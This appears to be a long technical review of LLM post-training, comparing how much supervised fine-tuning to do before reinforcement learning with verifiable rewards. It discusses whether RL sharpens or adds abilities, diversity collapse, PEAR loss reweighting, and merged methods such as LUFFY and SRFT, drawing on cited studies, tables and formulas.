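
Another candidate predictor is the SFT checkpoint's entropy. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) ran GRPO from a series of Qwen checkpoints with increasing amounts of SFT. The best pass@10 that GRPO reached fell from 81% to 48% as SFT increased. This outcome correlated at 0.69 with entropy before RL and at −0.75 with pass@1 before RL, so the checkpoints with the highest pass@1 tended to do worst. Aphale and Liu attribute this to overtrained models producing nearly identical samples, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward. A second series, of DeepSeek models, showed no such reversal. Both series were measured by pass@10, which falls more than pass@1 when a model's answers become alike.

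### Ding and colleagues' fitted ceilings

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) viewed long SFT more favourably in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, started RL from checkpoints along the way, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives accuracy on 2,157 mathematics problems.

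| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 74.3 (fitted ceiling) | 3.0 |
| Best method merging SFT and RL | 72.7 (fitted ceiling) | 12.2 |
| SFT alone | 76.9 | 67.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 78.1 | 70.4 |

On Llama, RL alone barely improved on the base model's 2.1%, which is consistent with the sparse-reward argument. SFT followed by RL reached 68.7% with the same RL algorithm as the RL-only run, and the 70.4% came from a stronger version of that algorithm. SFT produced most of the improvement on both models. It also had a large advantage, because R1 is a far larger model and its full solutions contain much more information than the final answers used in RL.

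Two of the Qwen figures are ceilings, which are estimates of where a run would level off with unlimited RL compute. Leaving out a small offset that some runs needed, Ding and colleagues fitted this curve to each run:

$$P(x) = P_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{SFT}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}$$

P(x) is the score after x units of RL compute, P_SFT is the score when RL starts, and A is the ceiling. C is the compute at which RL has delivered half of its eventual gain, and B controls how sharply the curve bends. The gap A − P_SFT is the most RL can add to the score, and Ding and colleagues call it plasticity.

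One of the best Qwen checkpoints had an SFT score of 77.3%, a ceiling of 84.0%, a C of 16 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) and a B of 1.6. Its curve reaches 80.7% after 16 exaFLOPs of RL and 83.3% after about 63 exaFLOPs, when it has made 90% of the possible gain.

The ceilings, including the 84.0%, are extrapolated, not measured. Ding and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first part of a run's data (71% on average) and predicting the rest, with a typical error of about 0.9 points. That supports short extrapolations much more than long ones. For one checkpoint trained on easy problems, B was only 0.3, so reaching 90% of the predicted gain would take about 65,000 exaFLOPs, nearly 50 times the compute of the longest SFT run in the study.

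The ceiling for RL alone also depends on the set-up. It was 74.3% in the first comparison, but 77.3% in later experiments with stronger RL and a different set of prompts, close to the best SFT-only score of 77.7% in those experiments.

### When to switch to RL

Ding and colleagues advise switching from SFT to RL once the held-out loss has flattened. They define the stable period as the part of SFT in which this loss is within 2% of its minimum. They count a later rise of 2% to 10% as mild overfitting and a larger one as severe. Most of their highest ceilings came from switching during the stable period. Training on the easy problems for about 31 passes caused severe overfitting, and the ceiling dropped sharply.

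From practical experience, Verma similarly advises stopping fine-tuning when the loss and the share of correctly predicted tokens level off. The loss on held-out examples is safer to watch than the training loss, which can keep falling as the model memorises its demonstrations.

The next table shows some of the Qwen2.5-7B checkpoints. Every RL run behind it used the stronger algorithm.

| SFT data | Passes | SFT score (%) | Fitted ceiling (%) |
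|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.7 | 77.3 |
| 1,000 selected solutions | 1 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| 1,000 selected solutions | 5 | 73.1 | 75.9 |
| 102,000 easy | 5.4 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| 102,000 mixed | 5.4 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| 102,000 hard | 5.4 | 76.2 | 82.8 |
| 889,000 | 0.2 | 69.2 | 82.5 |
| 889,000 | 0.4 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| 889,000 | 4 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| 889,000 | 8 | 76.2 | 84.0 |

The amount of data appears to matter more than the timing. Fine-tuning on a thousand solutions gave the model a much better start, but no higher ceiling than RL alone. Ding and colleagues also found that datasets with a lower minimum held-out loss tended to have a higher best ceiling (correlation −0.92). They measured every dataset's loss on the same 199 problems, which avoids the difficulty Kang and colleagues had in comparing datasets.

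The evidence on timing is less clear. With the largest dataset, Ding and colleagues contrast a ceiling of 80.7% after 0.4 passes with one of 84.0% after four, but the ceiling after only 0.2 passes was 82.5%. The ceilings for the hard problems also vary irregularly across successive checkpoints (78.1%, 77.8%, 82.8%, 80.3% and 78.7%), while the SFT scores change smoothly. Differences of two or three points between ceilings could easily come from the fitting.

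Measured scores are a better test. On Llama-3.2-3B, Ding and colleagues got a best result of 70.4% from a checkpoint in the stable period, compared with 65.5% from an earlier one. They also trained Qwen2.5-14B on 55,000 solutions, then ran 200 steps of RL from three points in that training.

| SFT steps | SFT score (%) | Best score after RL (%) | RL gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8 | 74.5 | 14.7 |
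| 172 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 3.1 |
| 1,720 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 1.2 |

Ten times as much SFT raised the final score by 1 point, about one standard error of a single score on this test. So some SFT clearly helped the 14B model, but the benefit of training to saturation is much less certain. Longer SFT may matter more outside mathematics. With the 7B model, starting RL after 10,800 SFT steps instead of 360 raised the final GPQA science score from 51% to 57%, though the difference is only about 12 questions.

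Results on other tasks also favor stopping SFT early. *SignalReasoner* (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter model for signal-processing mathematics and found that RL from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than RL from an earlier one. The later SFT steps had mostly fitted the training data while the held-out loss stayed flat, so the loss did not show which checkpoint was the better starting point for RL.

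*From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to detect security flaws in code. The gains from GRPO shrank with each extra pass of SFT, and the model that started RL after five passes finished 9.1% below the one that started after three. The results of preference optimisation, however, kept improving with more SFT. A possible explanation is that sampling limits GRPO, since preference optimisation learns from fixed pairs and doesn't depend on the policy sampling good answers.

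Too much SFT can also make RL unstable. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT, and only the run that started after 8 passes avoided collapse. The model with 16 passes had a higher pass@1 than the one with 8. But the gap between its token probabilities as computed during generation and during training was about five times as large, and a larger gap makes RL updates less reliable.

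### Comparing the two studies

Kang and colleagues warn against trusting SFT scores, and Ding and colleagues recommend training SFT to saturation. Ding and colleagues measure saturation by held-out loss, not by the SFT score, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that severe overfitting damages RL and that varied data helps more than many passes through a small set. On Ding and colleagues' set of 1,000 solutions, the SFT score rose by 4.5 points between the first pass and the fifth while the fitted ceiling fell by 1.1, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' warning.

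Across the 12 checkpoints from the 889,000-solution run, the SFT score explains about 40% of the variation in the fitted ceiling, close to the 43% that Kang and colleagues found for Llama. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because leaving out the earliest checkpoint raises the 40% to about 80%.

The two studies differ mainly on how many passes over the fine-tuning data are too many. Mistral's final score stopped improving after two passes. Ding and colleagues' ceilings peaked after four or five passes on the larger datasets and, with 889,000 solutions, stayed high through eight. Several differences in design could explain this.

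| | Kang and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two instruction-tuned, one base | Base models |
| Examples per SFT update | 128 | 512 |
| RL algorithm | GRPO | GRPO with DAPO's changes |
| Tests | Seven benchmarks, weighted equally | One pool of problems, 61% from GSM8K |
| Final score | Best measured score | Mostly fitted ceilings |

The difference in batch size could matter a good deal. Both teams used the same learning rate, but Kang and colleagues made four times as many updates per pass, each of roughly the same size. Two of their passes may therefore be closer to eight of Ding and colleagues' passes than to two.

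The RL algorithm probably matters at least as much as the checkpoint. When Ding and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO from a heavily trained SFT checkpoint, training collapsed. A version that discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and so wastes fewer updates, reached 78.1% from the same checkpoint. Some of the damage that Kang and colleagues attribute to long SFT may therefore come from using GRPO afterwards. Running both algorithms from the same set of checkpoints would show whether it does.

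The tests could also hide a conflict. A model can do well on GSM8K's fairly easy problems with one reliable method. If narrowing mainly hurts performance on hard problems, it would show up more clearly in Kang and colleagues' average, where two of the seven benchmarks consist of AIME questions, than in Ding and colleagues' pool, where AIME makes up only about 2%.

A sensible approach is to save several checkpoints around the point where held-out loss flattens and compare their pass@64 on problems like those in the RL stage. Short RL trials are less useful for choosing between them because, as Kang and colleagues warn, the model with the fastest early gains may not finish highest. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the quickest RL runs usually started from checkpoints with less SFT. A short run can still expose a checkpoint that collapses.

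### Designing SFT to prepare for RL

Developers can also change the SFT stage itself. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether better SFT losses lead to better final models. They trained models on logic puzzles using several published alternatives to the standard loss, then applied the same RL to each model. One alternative, which trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, gave Qwen3-1.7B its best score after SFT but its worst after RL.

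Pass@k at large k didn't always rank the checkpoints in the same order as their final models either. Kang and colleagues had compared models trained with the same loss on different data, so pass@64 may be less reliable when the loss changes.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two stages. A demonstration may start with a step that works well for the teacher because the teacher can carry out the steps that follow. If the smaller model learns to take that first step but would rarely continue the same way, it will take the step during RL and end up in a position it can't handle.

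Their method, PEAR, gives such steps less weight in SFT. In its basic form, it multiplies the loss on the token at position t by

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(o_j \mid q, o_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_j \mid q, o_{<j})}$$

Here T is the length of the demonstration, and each fraction compares the probabilities that the model and the teacher assign to a later token. The discount γ, set at 0.999, slightly reduces the influence of long continuations. The weight depends only on the tokens after position t. It stays near 1 if the model assigns the rest of the demonstration about the same probability as the teacher does, and falls if the model assigns it a much lower probability.

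A product of thousands of ratios can become extremely large or small, so the method limits each ratio's logarithm to between −0.08 and 0.3 and also caps the final weight. With these limits, a token gets about 2% of its usual weight if the model assigns much lower probability than the teacher does to each of the next 50 tokens.

Taking later tokens into account seems to be essential. After RL, a simpler version of PEAR that weights each token only by its own ratio did worse than ordinary SFT on three of four Qwen3 models. On the 8B model, average mathematics accuracy was 30% with this version, 36% with ordinary SFT and 41% with PEAR.

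The next table shows scores on logic puzzles, all measured after GRPO. RL used a different collection of puzzles from SFT.

| Base model | No SFT (%) | Ordinary SFT (%) | PEAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

On mathematics, PEAR raised the average final score by 3 to 6 points for five of the six models tested. The sixth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, went from 14% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues think PEAR helped this model most because its outputs differed most from those of the new teacher, Qwen3-8B. But ordinary SFT followed by RL left it at 36% on MATH-500, compared with 63% for another model of the same size, so the baseline was unusually poor. The comparison also doesn't include a run that skipped the new SFT stage, which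 might have worked better than either version.

PEAR needs the teacher's probability for every token, which companies with closed models rarely provide. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities with other Qwen3 models. PEAR still beat ordinary SFT by a wide margin with every substitute, and with the best one it matched the pass@1 it achieved with the true teacher's probabilities. The substitutes came from the same model family as the teacher, which makes this an easier case than using Qwen3 to stand in for GPT-4o, for example.

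The gains appeared across several models and two kinds of task, which is good evidence that the SFT loss affects what RL can achieve. The size of PEAR's advantage over well-tuned SFT is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues used one standard learning rate for each kind of task. Limozin and colleagues' work on SFT baselines showed that changing such settings alone can raise scores by several points.

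Another option is to repair an overtrained checkpoint before RL. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called Rejuvenation, which blends the SFT model's weights with those of the base model and resets selected neurons. The aim is to restore the model's ability to learn without discarding everything it gained from the demonstrations.

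## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's score by helping it more reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally, which researchers call sharpening, or by teaching it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If RL only sharpens, the earlier training stages limit what the finished model can do, and drawing enough samples from the SFT checkpoint could produce the same solutions.

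*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at a large k stays level or falls, RL has mostly shifted probability among solutions the model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the earlier checkpoint could not solve with the same number of samples, RL has expanded the range of problems it can solve.

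Suppose a base model solves 40 of 100 problems in half of its attempts, another 40 in 2% of attempts, and the last 20 never. Its pass@1 is 21% and its pass@256 is 80%. Suppose RL then raises the success rate to about 95% on the first 40 problems and on 20 of the rarely solved ones, but the model no longer solves the other 20 rarely solved problems. Pass@1 rises to about 57% and pass@256 falls to 60%. To raise pass@256 clearly above 80%, the RL-trained model would have to solve some of the 20 problems that the base model never solved.

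The test has two weaknesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a pass@256 of 23%. The model may also be able to solve a problem that it gets wrong in all 256 samples. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing in all 256 samples, and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without further training.

### The case for sharpening

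*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RL with verifiable rewards doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do. RL-trained models did better with one sample per problem, but their base models overtook them when both drew many samples. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this line of work also found that distillation from a stronger teacher did raise pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k samples, presumably because the teacher's answers contain solutions that the student would not have sampled.

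This result is plausible because RL can't reinforce a solution the model never samples, and it most often reinforces the correct solutions that the model already samples most.

### Why pass@k can fall while a model learns

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling pass@k doesn't mean RL taught the model nothing. For a problem with success rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

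$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times that increase. At k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is one in eight. A problem with one right answer in a group of eight therefore usually counts as solved already. Further training on it can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the model's favourite solutions.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes. The share of training problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems with little left to learn. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder test sets barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

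Chen and colleagues then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before. Some of the change in both directions could be due to chance in sampling, and a second set of 256 samples from the base model would show how much.

In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, with larger drops at higher success rates. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight wrong answers, but this set-up gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training can make those answers less likely and others more likely.

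Average scores can hide these gains and losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model no longer solves. It tested a training method that preserves the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from retaining this ability, which the overall gain in pass@1 didn't show.

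Sharpening single steps can also amount to a new ability on whole problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a 20-step solution in 0.08% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes 36%. RL that only made familiar steps more reliable could therefore let the model often solve a problem it almost never solved before.

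### Choosing a method and getting better at it

Nobody knows exactly which methods most models learned in pretraining. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model learned by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Numbers wrap round after 10, so 9 × 4 gives 3, and each problem replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number.

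The model can work forward through the operations or backward from the end. Working forward suits evaluation problems and working backward suits inversion problems, although either method can in principle solve both. The researchers fine-tuned each model on forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or a random mixture of the two, using problems of two to five steps. They then ran GRPO on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives pass@1 percentages on new problems of six to nine steps.

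| Problems | Training | Forward only | Backward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | SFT | 57.0 | 24.5 | 47.0 |
| All | SFT, then RL on 2–5 steps | 48.0 | 18.4 | 60.0 |
| All | SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 58.3 | 50.8 | 95.7 |
| Evaluation | SFT | 97.1 | 11.9 | 64.3 |
| Evaluation | SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 99.3 | 11.6 | 97.1 |
| Inversion | SFT | 10.7 | 38.9 | 27.1 |
| Inversion | SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 11.0 | 96.0 | 94.1 |

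Only the models that had seen both methods nearly solved the harder set. Within about 40 RL steps, they learned to match the method to the problem. The single-method models never discovered the missing method, and their scores on problems suited to it stayed at 11% to 12%.

RL also made the backward method more reliable. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems without learning any new approach. RL had to use harder problems than SFT had, because RL on two-to-five-step problems lowered the scores of both single-method models.

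Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the mixed model's gain mainly to choosing the right method, but the single-method scores suggest a more even split. A model that always chose correctly, but used each method no better than after SFT, would score about 68%. Better choices would then explain 21 of the 49 points gained, and better backward reasoning would explain most of the rest. The improvement in reasoning would get less credit if it were counted first, because a reliable method helps little when the model often picks the wrong one.

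They also tested whether RL could teach the model to solve problems in which each part uses the answer to the previous one. RL greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts when SFT had included two-part problems, but brought no improvement when SFT had covered only the separate skills. This conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

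Some of these failures may be due to training settings. At five times the usual learning rate, the mixed model earned a reward on only 51% to 54% of its samples in three of four configurations, compared with 97% in the main set-up. So when a single-method model fails to find a second method under one set of hyperparameters, that is only modest evidence that RL can't find it.

### Rewarding correctness or confidence

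If RL only sharpened existing abilities, rewarding a model for its own confidence should work about as well as rewarding it for right answers. Mittal and colleagues tested this by changing only the objective of the RL procedure. For pure sharpening, they rewarded each response with the log-probability the original model gave it, without checking the answer.

They also tried two methods that sharpen without training. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. Power sampling draws whole responses in proportion to a power of their probability, which favours likely ones. Each cell in the table gives pass@1, then pass@16, in per cent.

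| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 / 87.5 | 38.2 / 76.3 | 29.5 / 45.6 |
| Beam search | 69.2 / – | 44.8 / – | 30.0 / – |
| Power sampling (fourth power) | 65.8 / 85.5 | 46.3 / 72.2 | 27.6 / 52.2 |
| RL for confidence, best checkpoint | 63.5 / 88.9 | 40.9 / 79.5 | 35.4 / 60.0 |
| RL for confidence, last checkpoint | 19.6 / 26.3 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 12.0 / 23.3 |
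| RL for right answers, last checkpoint | 66.9 / 87.9 | 51.5 / 76.9 | 40.9 / 66.7 |

Training for confidence raised scores at first, but they then collapsed even though the reward kept rising. Each extra token lowers the log-probability of a response, so the objective favours very short responses. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the response length during training, the last Qwen2.5-3B checkpoint scored 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

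The MATH-500 results fit the sharpening view fairly well. RL that rewarded right answers left pass@16 almost unchanged in both models, and beam search, which requires no training, gave Qwen2.5-3B a higher pass@1 than RL did. On AIME, RL that rewarded right answers did clearly better than every form of sharpening and raised pass@16 by 21 points. But the best confidence-trained checkpoint also raised it by 14 points without any information about which answers were right, so a rise in pass@16 alone can't prove that a model has a new ability. Sixteen samples are also too few to distinguish problems a model rarely solves from problems it can't solve, since a problem it solves 2% of the time has a pass@16 of only 28%.

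### What small models can settle

Small models let researchers control what a model learns before RL and repeat the whole experiment, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did with three SFT seeds. Such experiments can show which conditions are enough for RL to succeed. One well-controlled case of RL finding a method that was absent from all earlier training would also refute the claim that RL only sharpens existing abilities.

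A failure in a small model is much weaker evidence about larger models or longer training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 steps and note that new abilities seem to emerge in NVIDIA's much longer ProRL training on difficult problems. They also cite *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), which found that reasoning carried over to harder problems when the RL problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. The survey of reward modelling likewise suggests that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do.

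Outsiders also can't tell whether a ready-made model's solution is new or resembles something in its pretraining data. Researchers could check this by experimenting on models with public training data and searching that data for the method the solution uses.

### Generalisation and forgetting

The title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, sums up a widespread view of how the two stages handle unfamiliar problems. Later work suggests that part of the difference comes from how long SFT runs and how varied its data is.

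*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) measured accuracy throughout SFT on out-of-distribution problems, which differ in kind from the training problems. Accuracy peaked early and then declined, even as the loss on familiar test problems kept falling. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy but generally didn't beat the best SFT checkpoint, and it worked only when started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200.

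*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found a similar peak, around 20% of the way through SFT in one example. RL recovered accuracy on unfamiliar problems but lowered it somewhat on familiar ones. Comparing the RL model with only the last SFT checkpoint therefore makes RL appear to add an ability that the model had earlier in SFT and then lost.

The early peak may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked that checkpoint by its score on the unfamiliar problems. Developers could also easily miss the peak, because they usually decide when to end SFT by held-out loss on problems like the training set, which would not have shown the decline. They would need a separate test with unfamiliar problems.

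The variety of the demonstrations also matters. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves in a simplified setting that SFT generalises almost perfectly to new problems that need methods common in its data, but that its accuracy is at most one-half on problems that need very rare methods. RL learns a more even balance between methods, which helps it generalise. In the arithmetic experiment, however, RL couldn't balance two methods when SFT had taught only one.

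Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the task. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that on-policy RL forgets less than SFT. One likely reason is that RL can succeed by favouring right answers the model already gives. In the ticket problem, the model can become right every time with a KL divergence of only 1.39 nats. Learning to reproduce a single 100-token demonstration takes 69 nats if the model first gave each token a probability of 0.5. Real SFT uses many demonstrations and is less extreme, but it still pulls the model towards text it might not have written.

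Bansal and colleagues also found smaller side effects from RL than from SFT in small models, as did Elcock and colleagues, though they always used a KL penalty in RL. Models still forget some things during RL, such as the rare solutions that disappeared in Chen and colleagues' runs.

### Loss of diversity by stage

SFT caused nearly all of the loss of diversity in the OLMo 3 Think model's answers, although RL is often blamed for such losses. Karouzos and colleagues found that the six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT, kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity in meaning. Those models were also much less accurate, so they may have kept more diversity partly because training had changed them less.

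RL can still narrow answers sharply on a particular task. On GSM8K, the RL stage of the Instruct model removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The narrowing also depended on the type of reward. RL-Zero models kept 99% of their diversity when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for working code.

Some of the lost diversity consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with the diversity of the correct ones. Real narrowing made up about 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming test and less than 10% on HumanEval.

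Narrowing a model's outputs reduces the benefit of extra samples. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 24 points for the base model but by only 0.4 points for Think, which was already very accurate and gave nearly the same answer every time. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct on pass@1 (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but lower on pass@16 (95.7% vs. 98.2%).

Answers can become more varied in wording even as their meaning converges. Think's stories used a much wider range of phrases than the base model's but were far more alike in content. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore the lost diversity, so the reasoning format was not the cause.

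*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why RL tends to reinforce what a model already does. Just before choosing a token, a language model summarises the context as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, these vectors pointed in broadly similar directions even for unrelated texts, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. When RL rewards a token in one context, part of the update therefore makes that token more likely in other contexts too. The model samples its most likely tokens most often, so rewards tend to make those tokens even more likely. Another part of the update depends more on the context and can counteract this effect, so the model does not inevitably collapse onto those tokens.

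### Changes inside the model

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's internal activations can depend on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. Their cosine similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On a logical inference task, the similarity between these features before and after fine-tuning was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22 of 26. The autoencoder was trained on the original model and activates features only above a threshold, which could exaggerate small shifts. The study had no RL stage.

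In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses that information to answer. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Laubrock also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations.

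Each result below is the chance that a judge rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%. The probes typically reached 83% on short chat messages and over 99% on textbook summaries. Classifiers using only word frequencies did about as well, so the clues were easy to find. But the models' own answers often scored near or below 50%, and post-training made them worse on average. Two model families have a checkpoint from every stage, which shows when the decline happened on the textbook summaries.

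| Checkpoint | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47% | 62% |
| After SFT | 36% | 49% |
| After DPO | 37% | 49% |
| After RL | 38% | 50% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the decline, and DPO and RL did not reverse it. To find where in the network the change occurred, Laubrock combined layers from different Apertus checkpoints. A model with its first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 66%, while one with its first 8 from the SFT model and the rest from the base model scored 36%. The early layers were therefore enough to account for the difference, although some combinations scored outside the range of the two original models.

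Laubrock also swapped activations between the checkpoints at particular positions in the prompt. By the middle of the network, swapping the activations for the text had no effect, but swapping those for the question and answer cue that followed transferred the difference between the checkpoints. Both versions of the model still held the information about the text, but SFT had changed how the model used it when processing the question.

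Post-training can also get a model to use information it already contains. Several base models contained nearly perfect information about whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, but they used it in their answers only after post-training.

In a final experiment, Laubrock tested how easily training data can set the direction of such a change. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. Adding the examples improved the model's judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its judgements of chat messages, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats.

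## Would merging the stages, or distilling a larger model, work better?

For small models, there are two main alternatives to SFT followed by RL. Merging the stages means training on demonstrations and the model's own samples at the same time. Distillation uses a stronger model as a teacher and sometimes omits RL. Researchers have reported better scores for both, but much of the evidence for merging comes from comparisons with faulty baselines.

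### Three ways to merge the stages

The main reason to merge the stages is that GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every sampled answer is wrong, and a demonstration could supply a right one. In the usual sequence, SFT has finished before RL shows which prompts the model can't solve. Fu and colleagues also suspected that SFT moves a model too far from its base. When they compared models by their token probabilities, RL after SFT raised the score while moving the policy back towards the base model.

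LUFFY, which Yan, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a demonstration to each GRPO group. The model generates seven responses to a prompt, and the eighth is a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. If all seven are wrong, the demonstration gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If six of the seven are right, the demonstration's advantage falls to +0.38, so it has less influence as the model improves.

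Because another model wrote the demonstration, LUFFY also has to adjust the usual ratio of new to old token probabilities. A simple option is to treat the old probability as 1, which leaves π, the policy's own probability for the token. But then tokens with a low π barely affect the update, and those are the ones the policy most needs to learn. LUFFY uses π/(π + λ) instead, where λ is a constant. With λ at 0.1, a token with a probability of 1% has nearly as much weight in the update as one at 90%, rather than one-ninetieth as much.

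ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT. According to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026), it stores the problems on which every sample failed during RL, then runs a separate SFT step once it has enough of them.

Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, uses both the SFT and RL losses in every batch. It places demonstrations in the GRPO group, as LUFFY does, and also applies the SFT loss to them with a weight of 0.5 exp(−H), where H is the policy's entropy. The policy's own correct answers are weighted by 0.1 exp(H). An uncertain policy therefore learns less from the demonstrations and more from its own correct answers. At an entropy of 0.2 the two weights are 0.41 and 0.12, and at 1.0 they are 0.18 and 0.27.

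On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SRFT averaged 59.1% on five mathematics tests. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered this to 55.1%, and fixing the other weight at 1 lowered it to 56.2%. Each change also made the weight much larger, so these drops don't show that the weights need to vary with entropy. Fixing the weights at about 0.4 and 0.12 would have been a better control.

SFT followed by RL scored 54.5% in the same comparison, but SFT alone scored 54.3%. A gain of only 0.2 points from RL suggests that something was wrong with the two-stage baseline.

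### A theorem about the two orders

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that the second stage damages what the first achieved, whether SFT or RL comes first. They conclude that developers should treat the two as a single optimisation problem.

For SFT followed by RL, the proof assumes that the SFT model matches the distribution of the demonstrations exactly. It also assumes that both stages draw on the same distribution of prompts, that the reward is bounded, and that RL reaches the exact optimum of reward minus the KL penalty. The SFT loss then rises by

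$$C_1(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\right]$$

which is never negative. Here Z is the rescaling constant from the formula for the optimal policy. In the earlier three-response example, at β = 1, the increase is log 1.98 − 0.40, or 0.28 nats, even though the expected reward more than doubles.

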